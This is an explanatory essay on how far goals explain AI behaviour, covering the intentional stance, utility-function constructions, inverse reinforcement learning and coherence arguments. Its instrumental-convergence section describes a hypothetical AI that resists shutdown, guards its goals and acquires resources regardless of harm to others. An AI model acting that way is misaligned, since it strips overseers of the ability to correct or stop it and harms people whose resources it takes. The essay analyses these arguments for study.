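# Goal-directed and non-goal-directed AI: how far goals explain what a system does

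## What it means to explain behaviour by a goal

An AI system is goal-directed if its behaviour makes sense as an attempt to bring about some outcome. The usual example is a chess program that plays to win. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, have often reasoned as if goals alone would determine what future systems do. But many systems do not work this way. Some pursue goals, but habits, rules or reflexes also affect what they do. Others, such as a program that only forecasts the weather, may have no goals of their own. This matters because a well-known argument that advanced AI would be dangerous starts from the assumption that it has goals, as do many attempts to predict what it would do.

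### The mouse and the cheese

The standard toy case is a mouse in a maze, where the mouse may or may not be after the cheese. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a version small enough to calculate. The maze has three squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1.

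A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks an action, or a probability for each action, in each situation. "Always go right" and "toss a coin" are both policies. A *goal* is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that the system's actions are selected to bring about, either by planning inside the system or by the training or evolution that shaped it. Here the candidate goal is having the cheese. A *utility function* gives each outcome or history a number, with higher numbers for more preferred ones. For example, it could give 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

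If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by landing on the right when the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9) or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1), which gives a total probability of 0.70. Choosing left gives a probability of 0.30, so a mouse that wants the cheese chooses right.

Suppose an observer sees the mouse go right every time and concludes that it is after the cheese. That conclusion could mean any of three things.

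The weakest kind of goal explanation is descriptive, meaning only that the behaviour fits the goal. A mouse that seeks cheese fits the goal of reaching it, but so does a mouse with a stiff leg that can only turn right, if the cheese is on its right. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is ideal for reducing the flow of water, but nobody thinks it is trying to. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that any behaviour fits some utility function. If he is right, we learn very little from a good fit alone.

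A stronger claim is that knowing the goal helps an observer predict what the mouse will do in new situations. Kenton and colleagues turn this into a test in which the cheese is moved so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse discovers this over repeated trials. Choosing left is now worth 0.70 and choosing right 0.30, so the cheese-seeker switches to the left, but the mouse with the stiff leg doesn't. The ice could be changed instead, so that the mouse usually slid the opposite way from its choice. A cheese-seeker would then learn to choose left in order to arrive on the right.

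The strongest claim is that something inside the mouse represents the cheese, and that this representation causes the mouse to turn. A mouse could pass the test above without one. If it turned towards the stronger smell by simple reflex, it would still reach the cheese wherever the cheese was moved. We could tell the two kinds of mouse apart only by putting the smell in one square and the cheese in another.

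Kenton and colleagues use the test to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They accept the awkward consequence that a thermostat is not an agent. If its heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known. The same goes for most programs produced by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Once training stops, the policy is frozen and in general will not adapt to such a change, although the training process would have. On this account, much of the goal-directedness of simple systems lies in the process that made them.

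### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of judging goal explanations by whether they predict behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out the thing's physical state and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will behave as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

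Chess shows how assuming a goal helps to predict behaviour. In a typical position a player has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. Assuming that the opponent wants to win rules out most of the legal moves, though it doesn't single out one. This also works when the opponent is a computer whose circuitry the player knows nothing about.

Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) extends this to any such system, "whatever its innards". He recognises the risk that this would attribute beliefs and desires to everything. For example, one could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and then correctly predict that it will stay put. He answers that this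 description gives the observer no new predictions. The lectern, like the rock in the pipe, satisfies only the descriptive claim.

Dennett argues that explaining behaviour by goals captures something real, against the objection that this makes goals a product of human ignorance. He considers an example adapted from Robert Nozick, in which Martians with perfect physics predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords without ever thinking of him as wanting anything. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Indefinitely many different movements would have counted as ordering the same 500 shares, with the same effect on the market, and only someone who sees the order as an order can see what these movements have in common. Adopting the intentional stance is a choice, but how well it then works is an objective fact. Dennett also allows that it works imperfectly.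 When people hold contradictory beliefs or deceive themselves, he thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe or want.

Several writers on AI have taken up this approach. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) attributes beliefs and goals to an AI system exactly when that is a useful way to describe it, so it doesn't have to settle whether the system has a mind. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends debating how much sense it will make to consider future systems as agents, rather than whether they will "be agents". *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment, goes further. It holds that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many different ways, and expresses doubt that agents and non-agents form two classes that anyone could tell apart, even in principle.

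The stance is harder to apply to AI because it relies on knowing what a thing ought to want. For people, Dennett can start from a familiar list: survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Without the list, an observer must infer the goal from past behaviour, which usually fits several goals.

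### Goals as inner causes

The rival view holds that a goal must be part of what produces the behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trace this view to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in 1963 that a person's reasons for acting are causes of the action, and to later models of agents in terms of belief, desire and intention. Researchers who apply it to AI look inside the network for the goal. Knowing the mechanism would help in the maze, where the smell-follower and the mouse that represents cheese behave alike until the smell and the cheese are in different places. An observer who knew how each one worked could predict that their behaviour would then differ.

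Rajcic and Søgaard still see problems with this approach. Two systems may pursue the same goal through different machinery, so there may be no common sign to look for. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow is in effect searching for cheese, though nothing in its head represents cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity in real mice that tracks how far the animal is through a task. The two take this to show that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

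In a small experiment, they also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because a network that sorts points into two groups isn't bringing anything about in the world, and the weights are only one place to look for a goal.

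Another of their objections also counts against the behavioural approach. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and it might or might not settle for cheese that it could only eat tomorrow. In the three-square maze, it would make the same turn whichever of these goals it had. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective property, and that any measure of it reflects how well a chosen model fits the system. Dennett could accept that several goals fit the same behaviour and still reject this conclusion. He expects rival interpretations to tie occasionally, but holds that how well each one predicts is a matter of fact.

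The two views are also closer than they look, because Dennett does not treat a system's internal structure as irrelevant. A plain thermostat could regulate the water level in a tank as well as the heat in a room, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. If it could also see occupants shivering, knew some geography and had to buy its own fuel, the same internal structure would work in far fewer other settings, so versatile behaviour places heavy demands on a system's internal structure. Dennett expected some version of the idea that human brains contain structures matching our beliefs to prove right, but he insisted that this was a separate empirical claim, which could be false even if predictions based on those beliefs kept succeeding. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein accordingly examine both the internal representations of language models and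 their dispositions to act.

### Three designs

A *fixed-objective agent* is a system whose behaviour all serves one unchanging goal. One example is a robot mouse that chooses each move solely by calculating which one gives it the best chance of getting cheese.

A *partly goal-driven system* pursues goals, but some of its behaviour comes from processes that serve no goal, such as habits, rules or self-organisation (order that arises among the parts without a plan). A mouse, for example, looks for cheese when it is hungry, but it also keeps to the walls out of habit and freezes at a loud noise, whether or not there is cheese nearby. Some AI researchers, including Ben Goertzel, favour mixed architectures of this sort.

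A system is *non-goal-directed* if nothing selects its outputs for their effects on the world. One example is a program that watches a mouse in a maze and prints the probability that the mouse will turn right. Its training selected for accurate forecasts, and whether the mouse eats makes no difference to what the program prints.

Many real systems fall between goal-directed and non-goal-directed designs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, reproduces a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari that runs from level 0, purely reactive behaviour with no representation of a goal, to level 3, where a system keeps its goals despite distractions or moderate disturbance. The scale measures how firmly a system keeps a goal, not how much of its behaviour the goal explains, so a system only partly driven by goals could reach level 3.

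### Instrumental convergence

The argument that makes goals look dangerous is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that many different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Omohundro (2008) put forward an early version in *The Basic AI Drives*. He called the tendencies to seek these means "drives" and expected any sufficiently advanced AI to have them unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

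*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk, defines an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. Its example is a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so its utility function ranks letting that happen very low, and it will act to prevent it. It would also play less chess if its goal were changed, so it has reason to protect the goal it has. More energy, matter and computing time would help it play better, so it has reason to acquire them, and its utility function doesn't count the harm to whoever had them before.

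Bostrom generalised this into the thesis that certain means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He allows exceptions. For example, an agent might rewrite its own goals to win a trading partner's trust.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument about resources into mathematics. They divide the universe into *n* regions and give the agent a utility function that adds up the value of each region's final state: *U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ). Among the strategies its resources permit, the agent chooses one with the highest total. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, so that *U*ᵢ is the same whatever happens there. Suppose also that some plan for that region needs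 only resources the agent isn't using elsewhere, returns them, and produces new ones, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than went into making them. Adding this plan to a strategy that left the region alone cannot lower the total, because the other regions are unaffected and *U*ᵢ stays the same. If the new resources make a better action possible in another region, the total rises. So an agent indifferent to the region where people live can still have reason to use it. The theorems, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves say are not difficult, apply to an agent defined as a perfect maximiser, and they don't show whether any trained system resembles one.

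The argument also depends on how far into the future the goal extends. In the icy maze, the mouse makes one move, gets the cheese or doesn't, and the episode ends. Switching it off a moment later doesn't reduce its utility. If its utility function counted all the cheese it got over the coming year, switching it off would eliminate nearly all the utility it could get. Bostrom's case for self-preservation includes this condition by assuming a final goal that extends some way into the future.

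However, a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. Bostrom imagines an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still raise the probability that it had succeeded by checking them again and again, and if using resources had no downside for it, it would keep acquiring more for further checks. Similarly, a mouse in the maze that could melt the ice before moving would raise its chance of getting the cheese from 0.70 to 0.90. The one-move mouse is harmless partly because its goal ends soon and partly because it does not consider melting the ice.

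Ordinary chess software is harmless for a similar reason. It searches through positions on a board, and those positions don't include the program's power switch. *The Fantasies Around "Basic AI Drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project, rejects Omohundro's argument as misguided, and the argument is wrong about existing chess programs.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, set out in 2020 six traits a system would need for the argument to apply. Kenton and colleagues list them as self-awareness (understanding itself as part of the world), planning (considering a wide range of long plans), consequentialism (choosing among plans by their outcomes), scale (giving weight to effects far off in space and time), coherence (working as a unit towards the chosen plan) and flexibility (revising the plan when circumstances change). Each trait comes in degrees, and the chess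 robot needs a good deal of all six. Without self-awareness, it cannot recognise that its future games depend on the plug in the wall, and without scale, it gives no weight to next year's games. A satellite navigator has a little consequentialism, since it reroutes drivers around congestion, but not much of the other traits.

Ngo thought these traits would develop only if training selected for them, not automatically with intelligence. Training might well select for them if it rewarded long-range strategy in an open-ended environment. Even a system with all six traits might not seek power, since its goal could be to remain subordinate to people.

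Kenton and colleagues remark that Ngo's conception is much stronger than their own. The mouse in their example passes the test of adapting when the cheese is moved, despite having almost no scale or self-awareness. An AI system could likewise pass a good test of whether a goal predicts its behaviour without giving any reason to expect it to resist being switched off.

### Safety and prediction

We need evidence on which of the three designs is safest and which is easiest to predict, and the answers may differ. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe playing against a far stronger chess program, where the player cannot predict the program's next move but can be very confident that it will win. A capable fixed-objective agent might be predictable in the same way, so that an observer could foresee its results but hardly any of its steps, and this would not make it safe if the result were a bad one.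 A partly goal-driven system might pursue any one result less relentlessly, but to predict its behaviour an observer would have to know its habits and rules as well as its goals, and when each of them applies. A pure predictor may not steer towards any result, in which case the outcome depends a good deal on what people do with its forecasts.

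## Whether any behaviour at all can be described as maximising something

A goal can fit a system's behaviour without explaining it, as with the rock that blocks the pipe. Rohin Shah's claim that any behaviour fits some utility function is the most general form of this problem. The proof is short, and it shows what else a goal explanation has to assume before it can be wrong.

### A utility function for any policy

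Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. A random number generator controls its motors, and nothing in the robot compares outcomes or makes plans, yet it perfectly maximises a utility function.

Take the robot's *history*, meaning the full record of what it has observed and done, in order. Count each random number as an observation, so that the robot's policy is to make whichever twitch the latest number dictates. Then define a utility function over whole histories:

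*U*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one the policy picks at that point, and 0 otherwise.

The robot always follows its own policy, so every history it produces has a utility of 1, the maximum. No other policy can do better, and a policy that might at some point act differently does worse on average. The argument doesn't depend on the robot's twitching, so it applies equally to a chess program, a thermostat or the mouse with the stiff leg.

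Shah's own version adds up one point for each action that matches the policy. That works if the robot runs for ever, but it can fail if an action ends the history. If the policy is to twitch twice and then switch off, a robot that follows it earns three points. A robot that twitched twice but stayed on would miss one point, but if the policy then called for ten more twitches, it could make them and finish with twelve. Scoring the history as a whole avoids this problem.

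Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used an earlier version of the construction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to show that a system trained by reward could in principle avoid a list of unwanted behaviours, such as cheating when unsupervised or resisting being switched off. They let *H* be the set of histories in which the system behaves as it should. If any such histories exist, a reward given only while the history belongs to *H* makes good behaviour optimal. They call this example trivial, and warn that a learned reward model might be unable to represent such a function or might need too much data to learn it.

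So a perfectly behaved system and a twitching robot both maximise a utility function, and having one doesn't indicate whether a system is dangerous. The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't apply to the twitching robot. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem applies only when extra resources would make a better action possible, and the robot already gets the highest utility there is. It loses no utility if it breaks down, because every action it took up to then matched its policy. A robot that planned how to twitch as many times as possible would, like the chess robot, have reason to guard its power supply. An observer might not be able to tell these two robots apart until something threatened the power.

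Shah aimed the construction at money-pump arguments, which hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept sure losses. These arguments seem to imply that any very capable AI will look like a utility maximiser, but the construction shows that every system already does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this and concludes that coherence, meaning choices consistent enough for one utility function to represent them, does not logically require goal-directedness. Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that such arguments still imply some pressure on systems to become goal-directed.

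### Why it predicts nothing

Writing down Shah's utility function requires already knowing what the policy does in every situation. Someone who has watched the robot for an hour can fill in the values for that hour, but countless utility functions fit that hour perfectly and assign different values to the next minute. One gives 1 to more twitching, another to standing still, and another to walking out of the door. None of them gives the observer any reason to expect one behaviour over another.

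"The mouse wants the cheese" is a short description that still lets us predict what the mouse will do when someone moves the cheese, and it could turn out to be false. The history-based utility function, by contrast, is as long as the behaviour it describes, and it cannot turn out to be false because the observer can extend it to fit whatever the robot does next.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez extends the point to every object in the universe. Each one perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any other effects. He agrees with Shah that this doesn't make objects goal-directed. But he thinks that when it is a good idea for someone to model a system as a utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to that person. This is close to Dennett's answer about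 the lectern, since both make the explanation depend on what the observer gains from it.

### Restricting the utility function

Shah's utility function can fit any behaviour because it can reward any action at any point in any history. If we limit what the function may depend on, some behaviour will no longer fit.

Suppose a system picks door A when a lamp is red and door B when the lamp is blue, and the colour doesn't change what lies behind either door. If a utility function can depend only on which door is chosen, it consists of two numbers, *u*(A) and *u*(B). For A to be strictly the best choice under the red lamp, *u*(A) must be greater than *u*(B). For B to be strictly the best choice under the blue lamp, *u*(B) must be greater than *u*(A). No pair of numbers meets both conditions. The only utility function that fits the system's choices sets *u*(A) equal to *u*(B), which makes the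 system indifferent between the doors. But an indifferent system could just as well have picked A every time, or followed the lamp the other way round, so indifference doesn't explain why the system chooses as it does.

The restriction rules out more policies as the number of situations grows. With two colours there are four possible policies, and a preference between the doors can explain two of them, "always A" and "always B". With ten colours there are 1,024 policies, but a preference can still explain only those two. Seeing the system choose A under all ten colours is therefore informative, because a system without a preference could have behaved in many other ways.

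Somebody could object that the system wants to match the lamp. If an outcome is a combination of door and colour, a utility function can give 1 to "A under red" and "B under blue" and 0 to the other combinations, and the behaviour again maximises utility. Redefining outcomes this way is legitimate only in some cases. Someone who had promised to open A on red and B on blue would have a good reason to follow the lamp, although the lamp changes nothing behind the doors. A utility function over doors cannot represent keeping a promise, because whether an act keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier.

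Requiring utility to depend only on the state of the world at a given time isn't enough either. A complete description of the world includes people's memories and any camera footage of the room, so a utility function over complete states could reward a recording in which the doors match the lamp. The requirement rules anything out only if the description is limited to things like which door is open or who has the money, and somebody has to choose what to include. Formal measures of goal-directedness start from such choices.

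Another possible restriction is to require that the utility function be simple. Shah expects that a system with an explicit utility function inside it would usually be goal-directed, because any function that engineers or training could fit into the system would have to be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to describe recognisable goals. This is a judgement about the systems people are likely to build and doesn't follow from the mathematics of utility.

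### Working back from behaviour to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's reward from what it does. In the basic version, the observer knows how the environment works, sees the agent's whole policy and assumes that the policy is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their central theorem: a policy π is optimal for a reward *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

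(*P*π − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

Here *R* lists the reward for arriving in each state, and *P*π and *P*ₐ give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action *a*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, and *I* is the identity matrix. The term (*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows the policy. The inequality means the agent never gains by taking some other action once and then going back to its policy.

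In the icy maze, for example, let *r* be the mouse's reward for landing on the right and *l* its reward for landing on the left. The expected reward is 0.75*r* + 0.25*l* for choosing right and 0.25*r* + 0.75*l* for choosing left, so right is optimal whenever *r* is at least as large as *l*. A mouse that always chooses right might have rewards of 10 and 0, or 5 and 4, or −1 and −2.

Both rewards could also be 0. If *R* is zero everywhere, the left-hand side of Ng and Russell's inequality is zero for every action, and every policy is optimal in every environment. Observing an agent's behaviour therefore can never rule out that it has no preferences and just happens to act this way.

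Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's rewards, only one of which experiments can remove. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what the agent does, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as harmless. The more serious kind arises because the agent's behaviour in a single environment may not reveal its preferences. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, gives a smaller reward and the agent goes through it whenever that adds no extra steps. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In one layout, the agent heads for *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, which shows that *y* is rewarding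 and gives some idea of how much.

If the experimenter can build any environment on the same set of states, very few experiments are enough. The procedure first finds the best state by pairing states and letting the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Many pairs fit into one environment, so each round halves the candidates. A similar search finds the worst state. For every remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent, which places the state on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of environments grows only with log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, the procedure needs about 21 environments, with seven each for finding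 the best state, finding the worst state and running the gambles.

Amin and Singh concede that no real experimenter has this much control. They also ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only move walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest 0. Even the best single-maze method typically misjudged at least one square by more than 5. Choosing each new maze to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible worked much better. They prove that this strategy needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible one.

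Changing the environment can also show that no goal of the permitted kind fits. The mouse with the stiff leg chooses right on ordinary ice, which fits any rewards with *r* ≥ *l*. If the ice now carries the mouse the opposite way from its choice with probability 0.75, and the mouse still chooses right, its behaviour fits only if *l* ≥ *r*. Both conditions hold only when *r* equals *l*, which would make the mouse indifferent, as with the lamp. Kenton and colleagues' test of moving the cheese works for the same reason.

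### When the agent makes mistakes

All of this assumes that the agent always makes the best choice available. People don't, and AI systems often don't either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. To infer the reward function, an observer must split the policy into these two parts.

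Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by supposing that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict every action. It still doesn't help. Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy. They focus on three ways to split the policy, which for the mouse that always turns right look like this:

| Pair | What the mouse wants | How its planner works |
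|---|---|---|
| Rational | To turn right | It picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-rational | Not to turn right | It picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | Nothing | It turns right whatever the reward |

The rational pair uses Shah's trick, which gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does in each state and 0 for anything else. The anti-rational pair combines the negative of that reward with a planner that minimises reward, so it produces the same policy.

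The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest account doesn't show which planner and reward are correct. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Given a program for the simplest planner and reward that fit the behaviour, a short extra piece of code can run the planner on the reward to recover the policy. Another short piece can turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. Each of the three therefore needs a program at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest account. Simplicity can't even settle whether someone wants a thing or its opposite, since reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols to the program.

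The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible account of a person is one character long. It also does not establish whether the sensible account is much longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, because a realistic account would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving preferences from behaviour despite a long search.

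The three pairs all produce the same policy, so someone who only wants to predict what the agent will do wherever that policy applies doesn't have to choose between them. The choice matters to anyone who wants to help the agent get what it wants, or to predict what will happen if its planner improves. Suppose a chess program usually loses. It might be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and mostly succeeding. With more computing time, it should win more often if it is trying to win, and lose more often if it is trying to lose. But this test works only if we assume that more computing time makes the program better at getting what it wants.

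Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort *normative* because they concern what counts as acting well or badly on a preference. People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement to show that people share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They suggest that a few such assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data.

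### Known goals and unknown beliefs

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, even if the agent always does what it believes will best achieve that goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent picks whatever it expects to give the most utility, that the observer can see the utility the agent gets, and that the agent correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the environment where it was trained. They call this last assumption *grounding*. The observer still doesn't know the agent's *world model*, its picture of how those effects come about.

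Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure also affects their outcomes. In the training population, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 0 succeeds for half of this group, and treatment 1 succeeds for all of it. Each treatment succeeds for a third of the other patients. Overall, treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Suppose the hospital then gives the AI patients who also take a drug that makes everyone's blood pressure good. Which treatment will it choose?

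The data don't settle which treatment is better, though treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice. The three-fifths of patients whose blood pressure was poor never appeared with good blood pressure, so nothing in the data shows how they would respond. Treatment 0 would succeed for 20% of all patients if it worked for none of them, and for 80% if it worked for all of them. For treatment 1 the range is 40% to 100%, so its advantage could be anywhere from −40 to 80 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues write out two world models that match the training data exactly. In one, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of patients on the drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 0 succeeds for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. An AI with either model would have behaved identically in training, but the two would choose opposite treatments for the new patients.

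Bellot and colleagues' general theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. In a case like this one, the worst possible result for one option must be better than the best possible result for the other. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Whenever the condition fails, two world models fit everything observed but lead to different choices, so better analysis of the same data could not help.

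The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was common in training. Suppose 90% of the training population had good blood pressure, and the success rates among those patients stayed the same. Treatment 0 would then succeed for between 45% and 55% of the new patients, and treatment 1 for between 90% and 100%, so the AI would certainly choose treatment 1. With these success rates, the prediction is certain whenever more than two-thirds of the training population has good blood pressure.

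This limits what a safety test can establish. Watching a system in one setting may rule out a dangerous choice in another only if the settings overlap enough. Bellot and colleagues also prove that whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful can't be determined from behaviour alone, since that too depends on its world model. They take these limits as a reason to design systems with known world models, or to find out what model a system has.

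### What "fully explained by goals" can mean

If a utility function may depend on the whole history, then goals fully explain the behaviour of every system, including the twitching robot, and saying so tells us nothing about any particular AI. The explanation is informative only if we specify beforehand which outcomes the goal may rank, how good the system is at pursuing them and what it believes. It can then be false, as it is for the system that follows the lamp.

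Anyone who wants to describe a system as pursuing a fixed goal can always make the description fit by adding to the goal. An observer could say that the mouse that keeps to the walls and freezes at loud noises likes cheese, walls and stillness after noise, rather than calling it partly goal-driven. Each addition improves the fit but makes the goal less useful for predicting anything new, and with enough additions the goal becomes Shah's utility function. None of these theorems determines when to stop adding, so any line between a fixed-objective agent with a complicated goal and a partly goal-driven system depends partly on how complicated a goal we are willing to accept.

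The theorems also do not show what kinds of system training tends to produce. They concern what is possible across all policies, and training might strongly favour policies that a short goal describes well, or policies full of habits. To find out, researchers have to put trained systems in situations where a goal and a habit would lead to different actions, check that the system has noticed what changed, and see whether the same short goal still predicts its actions.

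## Whether pressure to avoid losses makes systems goal-directed

Training might favour systems that a short goal describes well, because a system that works against itself wastes resources. The *coherence argument* turns this idea into a prediction about advanced AI. If a system's preferences are inconsistent, someone can get it to accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. A capable system would avoid such trades, so its preferences must be consistent. It will therefore act as if it maximises *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

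### Money pumps

Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units. It pays one unit to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It now has A again but only 97 units. If somebody keeps offering these trades, it will have one unit left after 33 rounds.

No utility function fits these preferences, because *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A) would make *u*(A) greater than itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, calls the system's behaviour a *dominated strategy*, because refusing every trade does strictly better. Any of the six ways to rank A, B and C without ties would prevent the loss, so the argument doesn't establish which preference the system should give up. The loss can also happen without a swindler. In a version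 Yudkowsky takes from Omohundro, the options are three cities, and someone with circular preferences wastes their time on taxi rides between them.

Preferences about risk can also lead to losses. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that *u*($1m) > 0.9*u*($5m). The second implies that 0.45*u*($5m) > 0.5*u*($1m), which is the same as 0.9*u*($5m) > *u*($1m). No utility function satisfies both. This is a version of the Allais paradox.

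Yudkowsky turns it into a money pump. A coin toss decides whether a player gets nothing (heads) or whatever a switch is set to (tails). The switch starts on a certain $1 million, and the alternative is a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, the player faces a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million and prefers the second, so they pay a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands heads, they have wasted that penny. If it lands tails, they now face a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million and prefer the first, so they pay another penny to move the switch back. They have then spent two pennies to leave the switch where it started.

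Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently advanced AI will by default look to us at least roughly like an expected utility maximiser, provided we can't see it going in circles. He accepts that perfect consistency would usually take too much computation, but thinks people might be unable to spot the remaining flaws in a much more capable mind. He also concedes that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs.

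### Pressure on systems that already have goals

Shah objected that every behaviour maximises some utility function, so the need to avoid losses can't rule any behaviour out. In a reply published by AI Impacts, Katja Grace argued that an argument can show that some behaviours are much more likely than others without ruling any out. She also denied that a system is coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits what it does.

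She illustrates this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy sitting there. The other couple is arguing because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over. Similarly, two AI systems could behave alike for now while only one has conflicting preferences and therefore a reason to change.

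In another of her examples, an AI assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a more limited membership than the original $5 one. An observer could explain all three choices by saying the assistant likes agreeing to things. But if the assistant wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards.

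Grace sees three ways that such waste could lead to more coherent systems. The system might revise its own preferences, its designers or training might favour consistency, or coherent systems might outcompete incoherent ones. She expects the changes to be small. For example, a system that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue balls. It would then want much the same things as before but waste less in getting them, as a company achieves more if it stops switching between three chief executives with different plans. So Grace guesses that coherence pushes systems with something like preferences further towards pursuing goals.

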